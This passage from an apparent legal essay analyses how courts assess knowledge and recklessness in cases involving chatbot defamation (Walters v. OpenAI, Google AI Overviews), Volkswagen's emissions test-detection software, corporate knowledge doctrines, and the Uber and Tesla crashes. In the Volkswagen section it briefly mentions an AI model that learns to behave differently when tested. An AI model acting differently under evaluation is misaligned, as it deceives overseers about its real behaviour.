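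To protect free speech, American courts require public figures who sue for defamation to prove actual malice, which, despite its name, has nothing to do with spite. The claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or, in the wording of the order quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information. The second possibility, known as reckless disregard, is a stricter standard than recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*, which can be satisfied by a risk well below 50% if taking it is unjustifiable.

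Walters argued that OpenAI met even this standard because it knew that ChatGPT had "a proclivity to invent lies", left it online anyway and admitted that it could not monitor the lies, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. Cason held that Walters needed evidence that somebody at OpenAI had a way of knowing that the output Riehl received would probably be false, and that he had no such evidence.

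A hypothetical example shows why Cason treated the two kinds of knowledge differently. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about real people and 3% contain a false accusation. Its developer can be almost certain that about 30,000 people have been defamed. But an employee who picked one answer at random could not honestly say that it was probably false, because the chance that it was defamatory would be only 3%. Similarly, a newspaper editor knows that some of next year's articles will contain errors but doesn't know which ones.

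An average error rate can hide large differences between types of request, however. Riehl had asked the model to summarize a document it could not open, about a lawsuit filed after its training data ended. If OpenAI's tests had shown that the model invented 90% of its summaries in that situation, its staff would have known before Riehl typed his question that any such summary was probably false. They would not have known the exact sentence about Walters, but what they knew might satisfy Cason's wording. This reasoning would also resemble Menon's view that a programmer can know of a type of mistake without knowing its details. So an error rate for a narrow type of request could be strong evidence of actual malice, even though the general error rate is weak evidence.

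Cason rejected the negligence claim for a related reason. If a developer were negligent merely because it knew its model could make mistakes, no amount of care would protect it, and that would be strict liability. Walters needed to show what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken, and that OpenAI had not done so. He offered no such evidence, and he did not challenge an expert who described OpenAI's efforts as "industry-leading".

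Goldman therefore considers Walters too weak for anyone to learn much from it about future cases, and worries that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. Goldman also reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps to reduce false output cannot have acted with actual malice. Such a rule would go too far, because a company can work hard to reduce errors and still know that a particular statement is false.

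### The Munich ruling and the American cases of 2026

A German court reached the opposite result a year later. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the summaries had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It said it would appeal, Security Management reported.

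According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court held Google directly liable for three reasons: the overviews are in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as ordinary search results would leave the victims without a remedy. None of these reasons concerns what Google knew. Google's knowledge would have mattered if the statements had been someone else's, because European law generally shields companies that store other people's material until they learn that it is unlawful. The court decided that the statements were Google's own, so that protection did not apply.

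The kind of order also matters, because German courts can generally forbid someone to repeat an unlawful statement without finding them at fault, whereas damages usually require fault. The Munich decision therefore does not contradict Cason's view of what OpenAI knew. However, the fact that a model had made something up helped OpenAI in Georgia, because nobody at the company could have known about the accusation in advance, and hurt Google in Munich, because the publisher had no other author to sue.

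English law might also avoid the question of knowledge, because a libel claimant there does not generally have to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false. But a claim like Walters's could still fail. Tedone (2026) points out in *AI one year on* that English claimants must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the accusation.

American courts have not yet gone as far as the Munich court in the five AI defamation disputes covered by 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese news survey that runs to mid-November. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline for moving it, without ruling on the defamation claim.

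The activist Robby Starbuck got further. He alleges that Google's AI models falsely accused him of sexual assault, and in July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to end the case. The judge did not find that the statements were false, that Google was liable, or that Google knew anything. To prove actual malice, Starbuck relies on a theory that Calvert (2026) calls "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, in which a chatbot allegedly "rats out" its own maker. A chatbot's statements about Google would be poor evidence on their own, because if the model invented crimes by Starbuck, it could just as easily have invented an admission by Google. A court would need company records or testimony to confirm the admission.

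### Knowledge after a complaint

Asking what a programmer knew when writing the code works for Boonen's program, because he had picked the price and could explain it, but it works badly for ChatGPT. While training the model, OpenAI's engineers could learn how often it invented things, but they could not know what it would write about a lawsuit that did not yet exist. Asking what employees knew when the output appeared is no better for claimants, since normally no employee reads an answer before the user does.

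The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* criticises both sides' positions in *Walters*. If only real-time knowledge of an output counts, people have no remedy even when the company knows its chatbot keeps repeating the same accusation. If general awareness of errors were enough, companies could hardly offer chatbots.

A complaint avoids much of this difficulty because it gives a person a specific statement to check. In 2023 the Australian mayor Brian Hood learned that ChatGPT was describing him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had exposed. His lawyers sent OpenAI a letter giving it 28 days to correct the error. Hood never sued, so no court decided the legal effect of what OpenAI knew after the letter. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, argues that liability could then depend on whether OpenAI had a reasonable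 way to block the known falsehood.

In *Quoine*, B2C2 recognised the breakdown within hours, but the contracts already existed, and under the majority's rule later knowledge could not undo them. A chatbot, by contrast, may repeat an accusation to the next person who asks. If the company receives a complaint about the first answer before the chatbot gives the second, its decision to do nothing is evidence about its state of mind. This would have helped Walters little, because there was hardly any evidence that the accusation had reached anyone except Riehl.

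Even after a complaint, the model may generate the same accusation in different words, and a filter that blocks everything about a person also blocks true statements. The person who reads the complaint may not be the one who can change the model, and courts disagree about when they may combine what different employees know. But if a company confirmed that an accusation was false, had a workable way to stop it but let the model keep generating it, the claimant would have the evidence that Walters lacked.

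## Company knowledge in the Volkswagen emissions case

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that reduced their pollution during official tests and let it rise on the road. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to crimes that require knowledge and an intent to deceive. A company has no mind, so the law had to treat a person's knowledge as Volkswagen's. Several engineers knew what the software did. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, says he learned of it only shortly before American regulators made it public in September 2015.

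### How the software detected a test

Regulators measure a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the car drive in place, while it follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked whether the car's readings matched that schedule. The readings included speed, engine running time, air pressure and steering wheel position, according to the notice of violation that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in 2015. If they matched, the engine ran in a mode that met the legal limits. Otherwise, it ran in a different mode and at times emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the criminal complaint described in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Engineers had started designing the engine in about 2006 and soon realised that it could not meet the stricter American limits and also satisfy customers.

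A manufacturer can have an innocent reason to detect a dynamometer, the set of rollers on which cars are tested. On some dynamometers only two of the wheels turn, which a car's stability control could mistake for a skid, so manufacturers may include a test mode that switches it off. The link between detection and exhaust treatment incriminated Volkswagen. Engineers sometimes have a good reason to reduce exhaust treatment, for example to protect the engine in extreme temperatures, but software written for that purpose would respond to temperature. Volkswagen's software used the angle of the steering wheel, which helps to distinguish a road from rollers but has no bearing on whether the engine is in danger. Without an official test to pass, nobody would have had a reason to make exhaust treatment depend on that angle.

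Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on this difference in a 2021 case against Daimler, whose cars treated their exhaust less thoroughly at certain outside temperatures. The software worked the same way in the laboratory and on the road. The court held that using this software did not by itself prove the intentional and immoral harm the buyer alleged. The buyer also needed evidence that the people responsible knew they were breaking the law.

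According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen admitted as part of its plea, exhaust parts began to fail on some customers' cars in 2012, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving those cars in test mode on the road. They responded by making the software detect tests more accurately, and began using the steering wheel's angle to do so. This refinement is strong evidence that the engineers kept the code deliberately rather than forgetting to delete it after testing. The inference is much weaker for an AI model that learns to behave differently when tested, because the model may have learned the condition without any engineer writing it.

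### What Volkswagen's employees knew

American prosecutors mainly charged people close to the software. James Liang, an engineer who helped design it, pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2017 to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years for his part in hiding it from regulators. Prosecutors also charged Jens Hadler, who led engine development. They alleged that employees had argued about the project at a meeting he chaired, and that he let it go ahead.

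On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted Hadler and three other former managers of fraud. Hadler received four and a half years in prison and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The former head of development for the Volkswagen brand and a former head of emissions control received suspended sentences. Daily Sabah reported that all four could appeal, and cases against 31 other defendants were still open.

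There is less evidence about the most senior executives. Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million in 2023 after admitting his role, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. He said he had not known that the cars were rigged, but had thought it possible and accepted that possibility. German law treats this state of mind as a form of intention, whereas an American lawyer would probably call it recklessness. Prosecutors say that Winterkorn knew of the software well before September 2015, which he denies. The court suspended his trial because of his health, and there has been no verdict.

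Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. The last offence requires a statement that the defendant "knew was false". The company accepted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that it was responsible under American law "for the acts of its employees", so its plea did not depend on what Winterkorn knew.

Knowledge higher up did affect the fine. Prosecutors scored the company's blame at 11 points under the federal sentencing guidelines. Five of those points were for its size and for the involvement of at least one high-level person who had "participated in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of the offense". Volkswagen neither accepted nor contested this. At 11 points, the range of possible fines started at $17.1 billion, twice the estimated loss. Without those five points, it would have started at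 about $10.3 billion. After a discount for cooperation and a credit of $11 billion for civil settlements, Volkswagen paid $2.8 billion.

### The employer rule and collective knowledge

Some of Volkswagen's employees knew everything that mattered, so the court did not have to combine what different people knew. For a harder case, suppose an engineer at a delivery robot company sees in the test data that the robots sometimes fail to stop for wheelchairs. The engineer files a report, but the manager who approves the robots for sale never sees it, and one of the robots then injures a man in a wheelchair. Suppose also that a statute makes it a crime to sell a product knowing that it has a dangerous defect.

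American federal law generally treats an employee's crime as the company's if the employee was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The employee's rank does not matter, so the crime of an engineer like Liang was enough to make Volkswagen guilty. But a robot company would probably be acquitted if the manager who sold its defective robots did not know of the defect, and the engineer who knew did not sell them. This would change if the engineer had signed a false safety certificate to help the sale, or if the manager had suspected a problem and deliberately avoided the report on it.

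The collective knowledge doctrine closes this gap by adding together what all the employees know. Courts trace it to *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew large sums in cash from the same branch 31 times, using several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports. Under the doctrine, if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The robot company would likewise know that it was selling robots and that they were defective.

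However, the bank's offence also required a wilful failure to report, and adding facts together cannot by itself show wilfulness. The court allowed the jury to find wilfulness from the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal duties, which concerns how the bank was run rather than what any employee was thinking.

The doctrine has appeared only sporadically since, according to the law firm Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), and some courts have rejected or limited it. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in *United States v. LBS Bank* (1990) that prosecutors could combine employees' knowledge but not their specific intent. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to accept collective knowledge as proof that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government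 money.

The distinction in *LBS Bank* makes sense because facts held by different people remain true when added together, but an intention to deceive exists only if somebody connects a falsehood with the goal it would serve. Suppose the robot manager wants to persuade customers to buy and tells them that the robots are safe, believing it, while the engineer knows that this is false. Together they have the knowledge and the goal that fraud requires, but neither of them tried to deceive anyone.

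### Senior managers in English law

English courts traditionally asked whether someone who represented the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director, had committed the crime. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was too junior for his fault to count as Tesco's. This rule favours large companies, whose directors are far from daily work. If Volkswagen had faced an English fraud charge under this rule, prosecutors might have had to prove what Winterkorn or another board member knew.

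Parliament has since widened the rule twice. From 26 December 2023, a company became liable for fraud and other economic crimes committed by a senior manager, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every criminal offence and came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026).

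A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them, whatever their job title. Hadler, who led diesel engine development, would probably qualify. The prosecution does not have to show that the company itself knew about the crime. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, points out that good compliance procedures are no defence.

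Under English law, a company can now be guilty through people further down its ranks, but a senior manager must still commit the offence, which includes having the state of mind it requires. The robot company is therefore not guilty. Its manager may well be senior enough but did not know of the defect, and the engineer who knew is probably too junior.

### Intention in a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, does not think a court always needs to find such a person. Her theory, Systems Intentionality, holds that a company's state of mind can be found in the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, compares a company to a cook following a recipe. Anyone who watches the cook cream butter and sugar, add eggs and put the mixture in the oven can tell that the cook means to bake a cake. This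 is true whether a helper or a food processor beats the eggs, and whatever the helper is thinking. A cook who keeps producing pancakes but claims they were meant to be cakes would need to explain why.

In the same way, Bant argues, a company can be presumed to know the features its system needs to work. If the company claims the result was a mistake, it has to show how the mistake happened. Automated programs are part of the system, and their default settings can be good evidence of what the company chose.

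Two judges of the High Court of Australia adopted reasoning of this kind in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). The case concerned Captain Cook College, which sold online courses. The government paid the fees, and students who were still enrolled two weeks into a unit owed the government 120% of the price. The College paid recruiters a commission on students who stayed past that date. It knew that some recruiters misled people or signed up students who could not do the course. To guard against this, its staff called new students without the recruiter present to check that they understood the debt, and withdrew students they could not reach. About half the students left before the debt arose.

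In September 2015, the College removed both safeguards to increase its revenue. Its monthly income from the loan scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December. Of the students who passed the debt date, 98.9% completed no units, compared with 81.9% before the change.

The High Court upheld a finding that the College had acted unconscionably, which is a civil wrong under Australian consumer law. Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems" and inferred the College's intention from the safeguards it had removed. She included "default settings on automated programs" among the evidence a court could use. Justice James Edelman held that the regulator did not have to prove that any individual had chosen to use misconduct or unsuitable enrolments to make money. It was enough that the College's revised system used them for that purpose.

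Bant thinks two other judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot were more cautious. They said there was a "real" line between intending misconduct and intending to profit while misconduct was going on, and held the College liable because it took advantage of the affected students.

The College's case is also an imperfect test of the theory. Its managers knew about both risks and its chief executive admitted his part before the trial, so a court using the older rules could have found a good deal of guilty knowledge without looking at the system.

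Volkswagen fits Bant's theory well. The cars needed the test detection to gain approval, the company used it for years, and its engineers refined it instead of removing it. A court could infer that Volkswagen meant to deceive regulators without deciding what Winterkorn knew. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2020, in a claim by a car buyer. German law required proof that a sufficiently senior person had known. The court accepted that such a person had known because the buyer had pointed to good reasons for thinking so and Volkswagen had not explained who made the decision.

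For the robot company, the result would depend on why the report never reached the manager. If such reports normally arrived and a computer fault had lost this one, the company could show a genuine mistake. If it had told managers to stop reading test reports because they delayed sales, the missing step would be part of its system. The rules therefore disagree most when the company's own procedures keep the two employees' knowledge apart:

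| Rule | A fault loses the report | The manager reads it and sells the robots anyway, against company policy | The company has told managers not to read such reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employer rule | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty, unless someone deliberately avoided the truth |
| Collective knowledge | Guilty, if the court accepts the doctrine | Guilty | Guilty, if the court accepts the doctrine |
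| English senior manager rule | Not guilty | Guilty, if the manager is senior enough | Not guilty, unless a senior manager deliberately avoided the truth |
| Systems Intentionality | Probably not guilty | Possibly not guilty, if the breach was a one-off | The strongest case for guilt |

The middle column shows that Bant's approach does not always favour the prosecution. If one manager breaks a policy that everyone else follows, the company can be guilty under the employer rule, but under Bant's approach the policy is evidence that the company's system was not guilty. Bant does not propose abolishing the other rules, so a prosecutor could still rely on the manager's own crime.

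### Bad organisation and malice

One objection to Bant's theory is that it could treat a badly run company as if it had set out to hurt people. The College argued similarly that the law on unconscionable conduct did not cover "imperfect systems or carelessness", and that the College had never intended the risks to students to materialise.

Bant replies that using a system shows only a general intention to do what the system does. Whether the company also intended a particular result depends on how the system is designed. The theory allows for genuine errors, such as a food processor that breaks or a relative who sabotages a cake. What the company does next is also evidence of its intention. Correcting a fault promptly suggests that it was a mistake, while repeating the process unchanged suggests that the company was content with the result.

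This is a good answer if courts apply it strictly. Edelman said that a result is intended only if it is an end or a means to one, and that foresight only helps to prove this. By that standard, the College intended to enrol unsuitable students, since its plan to raise revenue depended on keeping students who would otherwise have been withdrawn. His finding that it also intended more misconduct by recruiters is less convincing, because the College would have earned as much if honest recruiters had found the same number of students. The robot company likewise gains nothing from hitting people in wheelchairs. However bad its procedures are, the injury is a side effect, and a court that called it intended would be making the error that critics fear.

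A lesser degree of fault would better suit a company that tells its managers to ignore test reports. Bant discusses an earlier Australian case, *ACCC v Cornerstone Investment* (2018), in which the regulator did not allege that any officer of the training company knew of a specific act of misconduct. Cornerstone had sent out recruiters who had little training and worked on commission, and it had no process to ensure they obeyed consumer law. Justice Jacqueline Gleeson found "callous indifference" to consumer protection, which Bant regards as probably a form of recklessness. Telling managers to ignore test reports shows much the same attitude.

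Placing the burden of proof on the company is harder to defend. In a civil case, it may be fair to expect a company to explain its system, because it has the documents. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove the defendant's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and making the company prove its mistake would weaken that protection. A court could avoid this by allowing, but not requiring, the jury to infer intention from the system.

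Bant's presumption of knowledge also works better for some kinds of software than for others. She describes automated programs as tools with no autonomy, which fits Volkswagen's test detection. Its engineers had written the condition, and the cars could not have passed without it. But if a robot learned during training to ignore wheelchairs, the company did not need that behavior for its business to work and may not have known about it. The presumption would then prove very little until somebody noticed the problem. In the example, the engineer noticed it, so a court would want to know what the company normally did with reports like hers.

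## Foreseeable harm and recklessness in the Uber and Tesla crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volkswagen's engineers wanted their software to do what it did, but nobody suspected Uber of wanting its car to hit people or of knowing that it would. A criminal case therefore had to rest on recklessness or negligence. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, but not the company. In 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla partly responsible for a death involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, in addition to compensating the victims.

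### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table below shows what the software did that night in the middle column and what people at Uber had decided beforehand in the right-hand column.

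| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Earlier design decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path | The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still | Unknown objects had no expected direction of travel |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Each change of label discarded the record of her movement |
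| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then moving along the next lane | The software generally expected bicycles to follow the traffic in their lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Unknown objects had no expected direction of travel |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and registered an emergency | The software had to wait one second before any emergency braking |
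| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | The software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether |

Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software probably did the most damage by discarding Herzberg's earlier positions and treating her as a new object each time it changed her label. She was walking from left to right, and a few successive positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane. Uber later rewrote the software to keep an object's history and to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

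By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph even without the one-second delay before braking. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At the permitted rate, the braking took 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

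Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car. Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on the braking conflict and left Volvo's system on.

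A human driver with 1.2 seconds to react might plead a sudden emergency, a defence later tested in collisions involving Cruise and Waymo cars. Uber's engineers, however, chose the braking limits before any emergency arose, when they had time to consider the alternatives.

### The case against the safety driver

Vasquez could probably have prevented the collision. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, including about five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity at the time. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that the programme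 was on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter gave no reasons, and Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain the decision further. She sent the case back and recommended that an expert establish what Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, "would or should have seen". What Vasquez should have seen is the central issue in a charge of criminal negligence.

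Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Endangerment is the lesser offence because it does not require a death, but in Arizona it requires recklessness, while negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence. Vasquez therefore formally admitted to a worse state of mind than the original charge required. Her plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking, because defendants often accept plea bargains to avoid the risk of a heavier sentence.

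At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was a question of "not if but when". Both could be right, since the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The agency also cited research on automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Uber may therefore have been able to foresee her distraction, but that did not excuse it.

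A Dutch court was similarly strict with a Tesla driver who took his eyes off the road for four or five seconds and caused a fatal head-on collision in or before 2019. Gaakeer describes the case in *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things*. The court convicted the driver even though he said he had believed that the car's automatic steering was on.

### What a case against Uber would have required

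Arizona's definitions of recklessness and criminal negligence, in the Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, closely follow the *Model Penal Code*. Both require a "gross deviation" from reasonable conduct, and recklessness, unlike criminal negligence, normally also requires awareness of the risk. For a serious offence like negligent homicide, prosecutors would generally also have to connect the conduct to Uber's directors or a "high managerial agent", meaning an officer or someone with similar authority over company policy. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company is guilty if such people engaged in, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the conduct.

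Arizona courts have convicted a company on this basis. In 2001 two men died in a sewage tank in Yuma, and a jury later found the utility company Far West Water & Sewer guilty of negligent homicide and endangerment, among other offences. The Arizona Attorney General (2010) announced that an appeal court had upheld the verdicts. Prosecutors also convicted the company's president, and Judge Weisberg upheld those convictions in *State v. Weidman*. Arizona law therefore did not prevent prosecutors from charging Uber with the offence to which Vasquez pleaded guilty.

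Prosecutors would have had little trouble showing that Uber knew about jaywalkers. It trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the company had put a person in the car to deal with what the software missed, so prosecutors would have needed to show that managers knew, or should have known, that this safeguard was unreliable.

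A made-up example shows how much the risk depends on the operator's attention. Suppose the software misjudges one jaywalker in 1,000 and an attentive operator fails to correct one in 100 of those errors. The car then hits one jaywalker in 100,000. If the operator spends a third of the time looking at a phone and cannot react during that time, the car hits about one in 3,000. A manager who knows about the phones is aware of this higher risk, which a manager who believes that operators are attentive would underestimate.

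Uber knew some of this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it checked the camera recordings infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. In autumn 2017, it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

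Uber's best defense is that it did not disregard the problem, since it dismissed nine of the 18 operators and retrained the rest. It could also argue that it broke no specific safety rule. Arizona required little more than a person able to direct the car if necessary, and federal regulators had set no mandatory standard for self-driving systems. Far West, by contrast, was convicted of knowingly violating a workplace safety standard. Without such a rule, a jury would have had to decide for itself whether Uber's conduct was a gross deviation from reasonable care.

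Prosecutors could reasonably have doubted that they would win, but the evidence of how Uber supervised its operators gave them a stronger case than the phrase "no basis" suggests. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury considered that evidence either.

### The verdict against Tesla

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did consider a company's reliance on inattentive drivers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and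 severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Tesla alone owed the $200 million in punitive damages.

Ordinary fault was enough for compensation, but punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Florida law defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless or careless that it shows "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety. Because indifference is enough, gross negligence is easier to prove than recklessness under Arizona's criminal code, which normally requires awareness of the risk. Judge Beth Bloom let the punitive damages claim go to trial because she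 thought a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and increase its profits.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads. Their lawyer said the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The jury also heard public claims about the system made by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla replied that McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

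The evidence about motorways is the strongest support for the punitive award. Tesla's instructions restricted the system to certain roads, so the company evidently knew that using it elsewhere was riskier, and it could have enforced the restriction in software. The name Autopilot and Musk's statements help explain why drivers might trust the system too much, but they are weaker evidence that anyone at Tesla expected deaths.

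A company can be responsible for a third of a crash and still have behaved more recklessly than the driver responsible for the rest. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury mainly blamed the driver, McGee. But McGee made a momentary mistake with terrible results, whereas Tesla had years to consider how drivers used its product.

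Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. But American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working weather radios, even though most tugs had none. Industry practice is a better argument against punitive damages, since a company that does what its competitors do may not realise it is taking an unacceptable risk.

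Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reject the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Florida law normally sets that limit, but the result depends on which figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, while three times the victims' full losses is about $387 million, well above the award. The limit does not apply if the defendant specifically intended to harm the victim, which nobody alleged here.

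Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had earlier declined to settle the case for $60 million. Tesla has since settled another lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

### The missing crash data

The two sides in *Benavides* also disputed Tesla's handling of the crash data. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a package of data within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the package. They hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had concealed nothing.

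The plaintiffs wanted the data because it showed what the car had detected before the crash, which helped them argue that the car should have warned McGee. Such records can also help a manufacturer. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas in another fatal crash, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

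Data from a crash shows little about what a company knew when it designed or sold the car. To prove what it knew, plaintiffs need test results, earlier incident reports and internal messages. The way a company handles the data after the crash can also be evidence. In federal court, when electronic evidence is permanently lost, a judge can tell the jury to assume that it was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to keep it from the other side. Even proof of that intention would not show that the company was reckless before the crash.

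The timeline of the Tempe crash is precise because Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive records and a playback of what the car's sensors had detected. Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's report in civil claims for damages, so families who sue need the underlying data and an expert to interpret it. This makes it more serious if a manufacturer says the data is missing.

### Foreseeable kinds of harm

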